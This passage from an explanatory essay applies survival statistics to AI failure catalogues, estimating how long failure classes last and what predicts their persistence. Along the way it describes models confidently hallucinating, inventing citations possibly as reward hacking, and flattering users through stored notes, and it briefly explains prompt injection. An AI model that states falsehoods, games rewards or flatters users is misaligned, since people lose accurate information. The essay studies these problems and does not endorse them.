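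Suppose testers checked the ten classes once a year and recorded the date of the first pass. Each fix could have happened up to a year before the recorded date. With the earliest possible dates, the Kaplan-Meier median is 4 years instead of 5, and the constant-hazard mean is 5.8 years instead of 6.8. Using the midpoint of each one-year interval gives 4.5 and 6.3 years. Both methods also have versions that use the whole interval, which avoids having to pick a date within it.

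Because the tests are annual, each recorded lifetime is uncertain by about a year. That matters little for a class that lasted ten years, but it matters a lot for the two classes recorded as fixed at one year, which developers might have repaired within a month or only after most of the year.

AI testers can sometimes narrow the interval afterwards by running the probe set on the versions released between the two tests, if those versions are still available. They can do the same for onset dates.

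### Classes that entered the catalogue late

Catalogues usually begin with some failures that people discovered years earlier. Suppose the ten-class catalogue started 4.5 years ago. The class that is now eight years old was 3.5 years old then, and the class that is now six was 1.5. The class fixed after five years was discovered seven years ago, so it was 2.5 years old when it entered the catalogue. The other seven classes entered when they were discovered.

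Any class that entered the study late must still have been unfixed when it entered, so counting it as at risk from the date of its discovery makes lifetimes look too long. The same length bias inflated the estimates of survival with dementia. Counting each class as at risk only from its age at entry corrects this.

The numbers of classes under observation at ages 1, 2, 3 and 5 then become 7, 5, 4 and 3, and the curve drops to 0.71, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.29. The median falls from 5 years to 3. The observed time falls from 34 class-years to 26.5, which reduces the constant-hazard mean from 6.8 years to 5.3.

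The correction needs a discovery date and an entry date for every class, so it can't be used with a catalogue that records only one of them. It also leaves fewer classes for estimating the early part of the curve, where the missing cases would have been. In a second simulation by Alligon and colleagues, 42% of cases ended before they could enter.

### Obsolete classes and lost records

A developer may withdraw a system before repairing it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. If this happened to the classes listed as open at 2.5 and 4 years, treating them as censored would leave the Kaplan-Meier curve unchanged, with an estimated 63% of classes fixed within five years. That estimate assumes that somebody could still fix those classes later.

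For the share of classes that developers actually fix, the withdrawal has to count as a *competing* ending. At each fix, multiply the share of classes that have had neither ending by the fraction of open classes fixed at that age:

(1.00 × 2/10) + (0.80 × 1/7) + (0.57 × 1/5) + (0.34 × 1/3) = 0.54

So 54% of classes are fixed within five years, 23% become obsolete and 23% are still open. The error can be much larger than 9 points. Alligon and colleagues cite research on stem cell transplant patients in which treating deaths as censored gave a 51.5% probability of relapse within five years, and treating death as a competing ending gave 31.6%.

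The hazard of being fixed is still 5/34 a year, and there is now a separate hazard of becoming obsolete, 2/34 a year. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes such hazards as forces that draw a patient out of one starting state into different end states. For an AI catalogue, the first hazard measures how quickly developers repair systems still in use, and the 54% measures how often a failure ends in a repair. A developer that withdraws systems quickly could have a high repair rate but repair only a small share of its failures, so a catalogue should publish both figures.

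Lost records are a different problem because the failure may have been fixed without anyone knowing. Clark and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis under different assumptions about such cases. Suppose testers lost access to the model behind the class last seen open at 1.5 years. If the class was fixed that day, the median falls from 5 years to 3. If it has stayed open for as long as the oldest class, the median remains 5. A review of nicotine replacement trials counted patients who dropped out as still smoking. A catalogue could likewise count lost classes as open in one version of its estimates, if it states that assumption.

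### Counting relapses

Kaplan-Meier counts only one ending per class. Suppose one of the two classes that were fixed after a year relapsed a year later and is still open four years after discovery. The time to its first fix is still one year, so neither the curve nor the 6.8-year mean changes, even though users have faced the failure for three of the four years.

One alternative is to treat the second open period as a new record. This adds two class-years and no fixes, which gives 5/36 fixes a year and a mean open period of 7.2 years. But the two periods belong to the same class and are not independent, so the eleven records contain less information than eleven independent records would.

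Another approach is to measure the time to a lasting fix. The relapsed class then counts as never fixed, which leaves four fixes in 37 class-years, or a mean of about 9.2 years. This is closer to what users care about, but nobody can know yet which of the four fixes will last. Recent fixes will look more durable than old ones because they have had less time to fail.

The time to first fix is the best headline figure because later events cannot change it. A catalogue can also report the average number of relapses per class by a given age, a measure that Alligon and colleagues recommend for events that can recur. In the example, this average is at least 0.1 by age two, and slightly higher after allowing for classes not yet observed for that long.

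### Years, model generations or research effort

The calculations above use calendar time, but a lifetime can also be measured in model generations or in the amount of work people put into a repair. The choice of measure can change which of two failures has the longer lifetime.

Model generations seem a natural unit of time for measuring lifetimes because most repairs arrive with a new model. The hazard is then the chance that the next release fixes a failure class, given that no earlier release did. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* models its agents the same way, with steps instead of releases. But it is hard to decide what counts as one generation.

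The most capable model in the world is a poor reference because it changes at irregular intervals. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leader on its Capabilities Index had changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and the median lead since then was about seven weeks. A failure discovered at GPT-4's release and fixed 350 days later would have lasted through no change of leader, while one discovered at GPT-5's release in August 2025 and fixed 259 days later, on 23 April 2026, would have lasted through six.

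These changes of leader also differ greatly in size. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the analysis that ran through June, but in the September data Claude Fable 5 took the lead at its release on 9 June. A lifetime counted in changes of leader could therefore change after the failure class was fixed.

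Counting one developer's major releases avoids some of this, but developers decide which releases are major. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026. A failure class that was open throughout survived either no new generations or six, depending on whether point releases count. Comparing developers is harder still, because the one that releases more often will seem to leave failures open for more generations.

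The best way to measure how hard a failure is to fix is to count its lifetime in research effort. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) comes close to this by counting how many consecutive rounds of prompt revision each kind of failure lasted. Each round was an attempt at improvement, so a failure that nobody tried to fix could not seem persistent merely because time had passed. The most persistent failures were specific to the task, such as arithmetic errors and the misuse of definitions, rather than generic formatting errors. But the study averages the length of unbroken runs, so a failure that disappears for one round and then returns counts as two shorter ones.

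Outside such experiments, effort is hard to measure. Developers rarely publish how many hours they spend on a failure, and the number of papers is a poor substitute because it leaves out work inside companies. Effort also changes quickly, as the growth in medical papers on language models shows. If the effort spent on a class doubles every year and each hour is equally likely to succeed, the class's hazard per calendar year doubles too. In a group of classes that vary in difficulty, this increase could cancel out the fall in hazard that comes from fixing the easy ones first, so the hazard might look constant even though both the effort and the mix of classes were changing.

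The main estimates should use calendar time, because it measures how long users are exposed to a failure and its units are standard. If the catalogue stores dates and model versions, readers can convert lifetimes into generations using their own definition of a generation. They could not work out the calendar time from a record containing only "fixed after two generations".

### Why recent failures seem to be fixed faster

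Comparing the average time to fix for older and newer discoveries will make developers appear to be getting quicker at repairs even when they are not.

Suppose testers discover ten failure classes every year, and developers fix one of each year's ten after half a year, another after 1.5 years, and so on up to 9.5 years.

| When testers discovered the classes | Fixed so far | Mean lifetime of the fixed classes |
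|---|---|---|
| 10 years ago | 10 of 10 | 5 years |
| 6 years ago | 6 of 10 | 3 years |
| 4 years ago | 4 of 10 | 2 years |
| 2 years ago | 2 of 10 | 1 year |

Every group has the same lifetimes, but repairs seem to have become five times as fast because the averages leave out the slower classes from recent years, which are still open.

Keeping only failures fixed within a set time can make the median lifetime look much shorter. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023) matched publicly listed security flaws with the projects whose developers had mentioned them when changing code, and reported a median time to fix of 34 days. To reduce noise, they kept only the cases fixed within 365 days, which left 62,800 out of 97,700. Of the cases they kept, 20% took longer than 150 days. If the excluded cases all took more than a year, the median for the full set would be somewhat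 under 150 days, several times the published figure. Even the full set leaves out flaws that developers never mentioned by number, including any they ignored.

A fair comparison covers the same length of time after discovery for every group and includes the classes that are still open. In the invented example, every group has one class in ten fixed within a year of discovery and two in ten within two years, so the apparent improvement disappears. Kaplan-Meier curves for older and newer discoveries allow the same comparison at every age that both groups have reached.

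Statisticians often use the *logrank test* to check whether two curves differ by more than chance. At each fix, the test calculates how many fixes would be expected in each group if both had the same hazard. It then compares each group's expected total with its actual total. Clark and colleagues apply it to a lung cancer trial in which one group had 54 relapses against an expected 70.6 and the other had 70 against an expected 53.4. The first group's hazard was 42% lower, a difference too large to put down to chance. That trial had 124 relapses, whereas the ten-class catalogue has five fixes to divide between its older and newer discoveries.

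## Predicting which failures will last from few model generations

If one kind of failure has outlasted the others so far, a new failure of that kind will probably last longer too. Researchers often base such predictions on a property that ought to make the failure hard to remove. But few failure classes have been through more than a handful of model generations, and a record this short fits many theories about which failures will last.

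### Three properties that might make a failure last

A *structural cause* is a feature that nearly all current models share, such as receiving text as tokens. A failure that follows from such a feature should last until developers replace the feature. An *adversary* is someone who gains from the failure and looks for a way around each repair. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. A *training incentive* exists when the failure raises a model's score on developers' own measures of success, so a repair makes the model look worse.

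All three are plausible reasons for a failure to last, but none guarantees that it will. Letter-counting errors had a structural cause, and o1-preview got around it by splitting the word into letters. Attackers can lose interest in a failure, and developers can change what they reward.

A university course taught in Cape Town in 2026 sorts failures into patched, reduced and structural. "Patched" and "reduced" describe what has happened so far, while "structural" names a cause and implies that the failure will last. If a developer fixes a structural failure next year, someone can move it to "patched", so the scheme can never be wrong. Adding a date to each label would make it a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

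| Label in October 2026 | Forecast for October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Patched | Every new model that testers try will pass on unseen variants |
| Reduced | The failure rate will stay below its original level but above the threshold for a fix |
| Structural | No developer's model will meet the criterion for a fix |

Each forecast also needs a probability, because being 99% sure of a wrong answer is a bigger mistake than being 60% sure of it.

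### A forecast about hallucination

The most carefully argued forecast of this kind concerns *hallucination*, in which a model confidently states a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out people's birthdays that way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

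Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage that. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four long-established benchmarks.

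Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" as an opening word. A developer can remove that habit with a single test, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. Reducing hallucination, however, often lowers accuracy, the score that most leaderboards report. If this is right, the "Certainly" habit should disappear quickly, while hallucination should last much longer.

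They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. The expected score from guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% likely to be right.

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues called reducing hallucinations further "an uphill battle" and argued that new hallucination tests would not be enough unless the main benchmarks changed too. They did not predict that the failure would be permanent, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which is about limits that more computing power cannot remove, describes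 the same benchmark incentive. Someone labelling hallucination could therefore call its cause structural, an incentive, or both.

### Scoring the forecast a year later

The AA-Omniscience index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, allows a rough check. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score rose from 33 in the April 2026 results to 44 in the September results, though the company may have changed the test in between.

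The same results give an estimate of how often OpenAI's models answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and scored 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 44. Three settings of Claude models had the highest accuracy, at 65% to 67%, so GPT-6 Astra got at most about 65% right and therefore at most about 21% wrong. If the questions were comparable, the rate of wrong answers fell by at least two-fifths within a few months.

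The class is still open, as Kalai and colleagues expected, but the rate fell quickly for a problem expected to be hard to fix. One condition of their forecast had also partly changed. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis had added this test to its main index and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks that gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The rate may have fallen because better incentives worked or because newer models know more. GPT-5.5 is slight evidence against the first explanation. It came out after the index changed, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it admitted ignorance less often than its peers.

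Hallucination rates also differ widely between systems. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 230 financial tasks. Eight setups made hallucinated claims in at least 16.5% of their responses, while four that ran GPT models in OpenAI's Codex software did so in at most 3.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fifth when the scoring ignored hallucinations and first when it counted them, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from first to fourth. A ranking that ignores hallucination can still favor systems that hallucinate more, as the theory requires, but some developers have reduced hallucination much further than others despite facing similar rankings.

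To score the original forecast, someone would have needed to specify in 2025 the test, the failure rate that would count as a fix, and the deadline. "Uphill battle" could describe either a slow fall in the failure rate or a fast one that took great effort.

### Does the incentive cause the persistence?

Hallucination could persist for some reason other than the one Kalai and colleagues give. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026, tests part of their explanation. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions. In a second condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the printed scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the total, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer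 who chose between the two methods by accuracy alone would keep the first, which gave about three times as many wrong answers for GPT-5.

That result shows that an incentive exists, but not that it causes hallucinations during training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by testing open-weight models from several stages of training on 900 questions that asked for legal, scientific or medical sources. Naboulsi registered the predictions before querying any of the models. Training after the first stage raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in models that had had this later training.

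But one registered prediction failed. If models invent sources because training rewards it, the rise in invented sources should have been greatest where the incentive to invent them was strongest, and it was not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model that has learned to follow instructions may supply citations just because the user asked for them. Proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

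Evidence on the remedy is mixed too. In the *Nature* experiment, models abstained more often when the prompt offered more credit for doing so. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), telling models to use their stated confidence to avoid a penalty hardly changed how often they abstained. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites experiments in which how the prompt offered the option to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. A catalogue can record "training incentive" as a possible cause of hallucination, but not as an established one.

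### How many fixes a comparison needs

Suppose a catalogue labels half its classes "incentive" and half "no incentive", and wants to know whether the second group gets fixed faster. A standard formula gives the number of fixes it needs:

d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (q × (1 − q) × (ln HR)²)

Here d is the total number of fixes in both groups, q is the share of classes in one group, and HR is the true ratio between the two groups' hazards. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning four out of five such studies would detect the difference.

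| True ratio of hazards | Fixes needed with equal groups | Fixes needed with a 20:80 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 191 | About 298 |
| 2 | About 66 | About 102 |
| 3 | About 26 | About 41 |

The ten-class catalogue in the earlier example had 5 fixes in 34 class-years. At that rate, it would take more than seven years of following 100 classes to see 66 fixes. RAND's finding that no characteristic predicted an exploit's life was based on 63 deaths, which is roughly enough to detect a doubling between two equal groups but not a smaller difference.

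With only five fixes, a comparison of two equal groups cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Even if all five fell in the same group, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in sixteen (6.25%).

Suppose a slightly larger catalogue has 26 fixes, and one group's true hazard is double the other's. The chance of a significant result is then only about 40%, and the estimated ratio must be about 2.2 or more to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction will therefore exaggerate the difference. If only significant results attract attention, readers will think predictors are stronger than they are.

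Someone testing several predictors at once may use the rule of thumb that a statistical model needs ten events per predictor. With three predictors (a structural cause, an adversary and a training incentive), that would mean 30 fixes. The rule comes from simulations that Peter Peduzzi, John Concato and colleagues published in the mid-1990s, in which estimates became unreliable below about ten events per predictor.

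Critics think the minimum of ten events per predictor has little justification. Eric Vittinghoff and Charles McCulloch found in 2007 simulations that five to nine were often enough. Maarten van Smeden and colleagues showed in 2016 that the results of such simulations depend heavily on how researchers handle samples in which a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly. Others prefer to base the sample size on how common the outcome is and how well the model should predict.

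The dispute matters little for a catalogue with five fixes, which is too few for three predictors even at five fixes per predictor. Ten fixes satisfy the rule for one predictor, but they give 80% power only if the hazards of two equal groups differ about sixfold. The predictors counted must include every one that somebody tried. If someone tests ten unrelated properties at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to matter.

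### Why 24 records can be worth eight

Tracking each failure class at several developers seems an easy way to get more data. Six classes at four developers give 24 records. But the developers use similar designs, train on much of the same public text and compete on the same benchmarks, so a class that lasts at one developer will probably last at the others. If ρ is the correlation between the lifetimes of records in the same class, m the number of developers and k the number of classes, then

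effective number of records = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, this is 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 24/3.1, or about eight. Adding developers hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number of them, the six classes would be worth fewer than nine independent records. It helps much more to add classes, since 24 records from twelve classes at two developers are worth about 14 independent ones.

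The formula also counts each fixed record as a separate fix. If developers have fixed half of the 24 records, the catalogue has about four independent fixes instead of twelve.

One way to account for the dependence between records in the same class is to resample whole classes when calculating an interval. The program draws classes at random, with repeats allowed, and calculates the result using every developer's record for each class drawn. It repeats this process many times. With only six classes, the interval is unreliable, but it is better than one that treats all 24 records as independent.

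Failure classes are also linked when one technical advance affects several of them. Training models to reason before answering helped with letter counting, ciphers and the reversal curse. A catalogue might record these as three separate cases of progress on failures of ability, although a single change in training produced all three. There may have been far fewer independent advances than fixes since 2022, and a prediction about the next failure depends partly on whether another such advance comes.

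### Labels written after the outcome

Suppose someone looks at the ten-class catalogue today and labels the five open classes structural and the five fixed ones not structural. The labels match the outcomes perfectly. There are 252 ways to choose five classes out of ten, so a standard test would give a 1 in 252 chance of a match this good. But the labeller used the outcomes to choose the labels, so the match provides no evidence about whether a structural cause makes failures last.

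The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat, because people look for deep causes mostly in failures that have lasted. For example, tokenization looked like a structural cause of letter-counting errors in 2024, but a list of structural failures written today might leave those errors out because the best models now make far fewer of them.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly answered one. The researchers therefore attribute the failure mainly to a poor model rather than a lack of information in the training data. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on R1's success, so the case cannot also count as a successful prediction that better models will fix failures of this type.

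Catalogue maintainers can avoid the problem by fixing the labels for each class when they add it. The labels need the same safeguards as the membership rules, plus an "unknown" option. Maintainers should publish them with a date before anyone tests the next generation of models. If researchers later discover a different cause, maintainers can add a second label, but they should score the prediction with the original one.

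Hindsight is harder to keep out of the labels for cohorts from past years. The compilers could give labellers only documents from the year of discovery, but the labellers may still remember what happened. An archived open-weight model whose training data ends before the outcomes could label the classes without that knowledge. Its labels would still need testing. Another language model, for example, forecast that 94% of one set of failures would persist, but its forecast poorly predicted how often they occurred in newer models.

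### What predicts the lifetime of a software flaw

Software researchers have far more data but have found only weak predictors. The main measure in two large studies is Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. It is the share of flaw pairs that a predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A value of 0.10 means the predictor gets about 55% of pairs right if a coin flip settles ties.

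*The Secret Life of CVEs*, by Przymus and colleagues, covers 62,800 cases, all fixed within a year, from 9,800 projects. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, by Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), examines 6,464 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. These flaws produced 32,857 dated records because developers maintain several versions of the kernel at once.

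| Study | Predictor | Somers' D | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many projects | Number of authors | 0.10 | 24 to 28 days with under 1,000 authors; 68 days with more |
| Many projects | Share of months with activity | −0.10 | 25 days in active projects; 64 days in less active ones |
| Many projects | How the language handles memory | 0.07 | 27 days if automatic; 56 days if not |
| Linux kernel | Severity | −0.01 | 2,115 days for "critical"; 1,562 days for "low" |
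| Linux kernel | Age of the version | 0.13 | 1,112 days in the newest; 2,677 days in the oldest |

The medians in the two studies are not comparable. The first study has a one-year limit and counts from the first public sign of a flaw, while the second counts from the day a programmer introduced the flaw.

Lifetimes vary so much within each group that some predictors barely beat a coin flip even though their group medians differ by a factor of two or more. A catalogue that published only medians would make its predictors look more useful than they are. Statistical significance in a large sample can mislead in a similar way. In the Linux study, several measures of severity passed a significance test although the differences were too small to matter.

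The strongest result, the age of the kernel version, may be partly due to the method. The oldest version in the study dates from 2019, so most of its flaws had probably entered the code by then. The newest dates from 2024 and also contains recently introduced flaws, which cannot have lasted long. The study also dropped records without a fixing date, which excludes unfixed flaws. An AI catalogue that counted from onset and compared old models with new ones would have the same problem.

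The relationship between severity and lifetime differed across datasets. In the study of many projects, developers fixed more severe flaws slightly faster, while in Linux severity made almost no difference. A study of Android that Przymus and colleagues cite found that more severe flaws lasted longer. If severity doesn't predict lifetime consistently across kinds of software, there is little reason to expect it to predict how long AI failures last.

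In the study of many projects, features of the project predicted lifetimes slightly better than features of the flaw. The equivalent for AI would be that the developer and the staff it assigns to a failure predict its lifetime slightly better than the type of failure does. Neither study tested whether a structural cause or a training incentive predicts lifetime. Samples of this size yielded values of D no higher than 0.13, so a claim to have found a strong predictor from a few dozen AI failures needs very good evidence.

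### Combining a small catalogue with prior beliefs

Bayesian methods can still give an estimate from five fixes, because they combine the data with a prior, a statement of what someone believed before seeing the data. A convenient prior for a constant hazard is the gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) is roughly equivalent to having already seen a fixes in b class-years. After the catalogue adds 5 fixes in 34 class-years, the average estimate of the hazard is

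(a + 5) / (b + 34)

An optimist might start from Gamma(2, 8), which has an average hazard of 0.25 a year, and a pessimist from Gamma(2, 40), which averages 0.05.

| | Optimist: Gamma(2, 8) | Pessimist: Gamma(2, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Average hazard before the data | 0.25 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Average hazard after the data | 7/42 = 0.167 a year | 7/74 = 0.095 a year |
| 95% range for the hazard | 0.067 to 0.31 | 0.038 to 0.18 |
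| Chance that an open class is still open in 1 year | 85% | 91% |
| Chance that it is still open in 3 years | 62% | 76% |
| Chance that it is still open in 10 years | 22% | 41% |

The two began with estimates that differed fivefold, and the data brought them within a factor of two. They almost agree on the chance that a class survives the next year, but the pessimist thinks survival over ten years is almost twice as likely. The pessimist's prior carries more weight than the catalogue, since it is equivalent to 40 class-years of data and the catalogue has 34. With ten times the data, 50 fixes in 340 class-years, the choice of prior would hardly matter, because their estimates would be 0.149 and 0.137.

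Critics could object that these priors are invented, and with so few fixes the priors affect the answer. A catalogue should therefore publish results from at least two priors, chosen before the analysis, along with the counts of fixes and class-years so that readers can substitute their own priors. The ranges also assume a constant hazard, so if some classes are much harder to fix than others, the estimated chances of surviving ten years are probably too low.

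### When past repair rates stop applying

All these estimates assume that developers will keep fixing failures at about the same rate. Automated repair could change that rate. Anthropic's study of automated researchers suggests how, but nobody has shown that such repairs last in a released product. If the hazard stays at the catalogue's average of 5/34, or 0.147 a year, an open class has a 64% chance of surviving three more years. If it doubles at the start of the second year and again at the start of the third, the chance falls to 36%.

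New training methods can also create failures, as they may have done with invented citations. New features can too, such as the stored notes that lead chatbots to flatter their users. A new class of failure has no history, and the old classes may be a poor guide to how long it will last.

Faster repair does not necessarily leave fewer failure classes open. By Little's law, if the average lifetime halves while developers introduce new classes twice as fast, the average number open stays the same. A forecast of lifetimes is therefore not enough to predict how many known failures users will face.

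A catalogue's maintainers can check whether the repair rate has changed by dividing the fixes in each calendar year by the class-years observed that year. But detecting a doubling between two equally long periods takes about 66 fixes, roughly as many as detecting one between two groups. With a small catalogue, they might not detect a doubling until several years after it happened. They should therefore give each forecast an expiry date and recalculate it after a major change in how developers train models.

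### What a small catalogue can still test

Five fixes are enough to reject extreme claims about how long failures last. If the average failure lasted six months, 34 class-years would produce about 68 fixes, not five. If it lasted 50 years, the chance of seeing five or more fixes would be less than 1 in 1,000. A single fix that holds up when retested on several generations also refutes the claim that failures of its kind never end.

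The opposite claim, that some kind of failure is permanent, is much harder to support. Suppose testers labelled several classes structural at discovery and have watched them for a total of 20 class-years without seeing a fix. The 95% upper bound on their hazard is about 3/20, or 0.15 a year, which is slightly above the average for the whole ten-class catalogue. This record is therefore compatible with structural failures lasting no longer than others.

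Researchers can also use a catalogue to score forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability that a class will stay open and the outcome, with 1 for "still open" and 0 for "fixed", so lower is better. Suppose a catalogue has 20 open classes, ten of which labellers have marked as structural. One forecaster ignores the labels and gives every class an 86% chance of staying open for a year, as the average hazard implies. Another gives the structural classes 95% and the others 75%. If developers then fix three classes, all non-structural, the first forecaster averages 0.128 and the second 0.108. If the three fixed classes are all structural, the first still averages 0.128, but the second averages 0.168.

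Three fixes are too few to show which forecaster is better, but the scores can accumulate over several years and catalogues. Comparing the two also prevents the common mistake of crediting a forecaster for an easy prediction. A prediction that hallucination will still be a problem next year will probably be right, but at the average hazard the same prediction would be right for about six out of seven open classes, whatever their cause.
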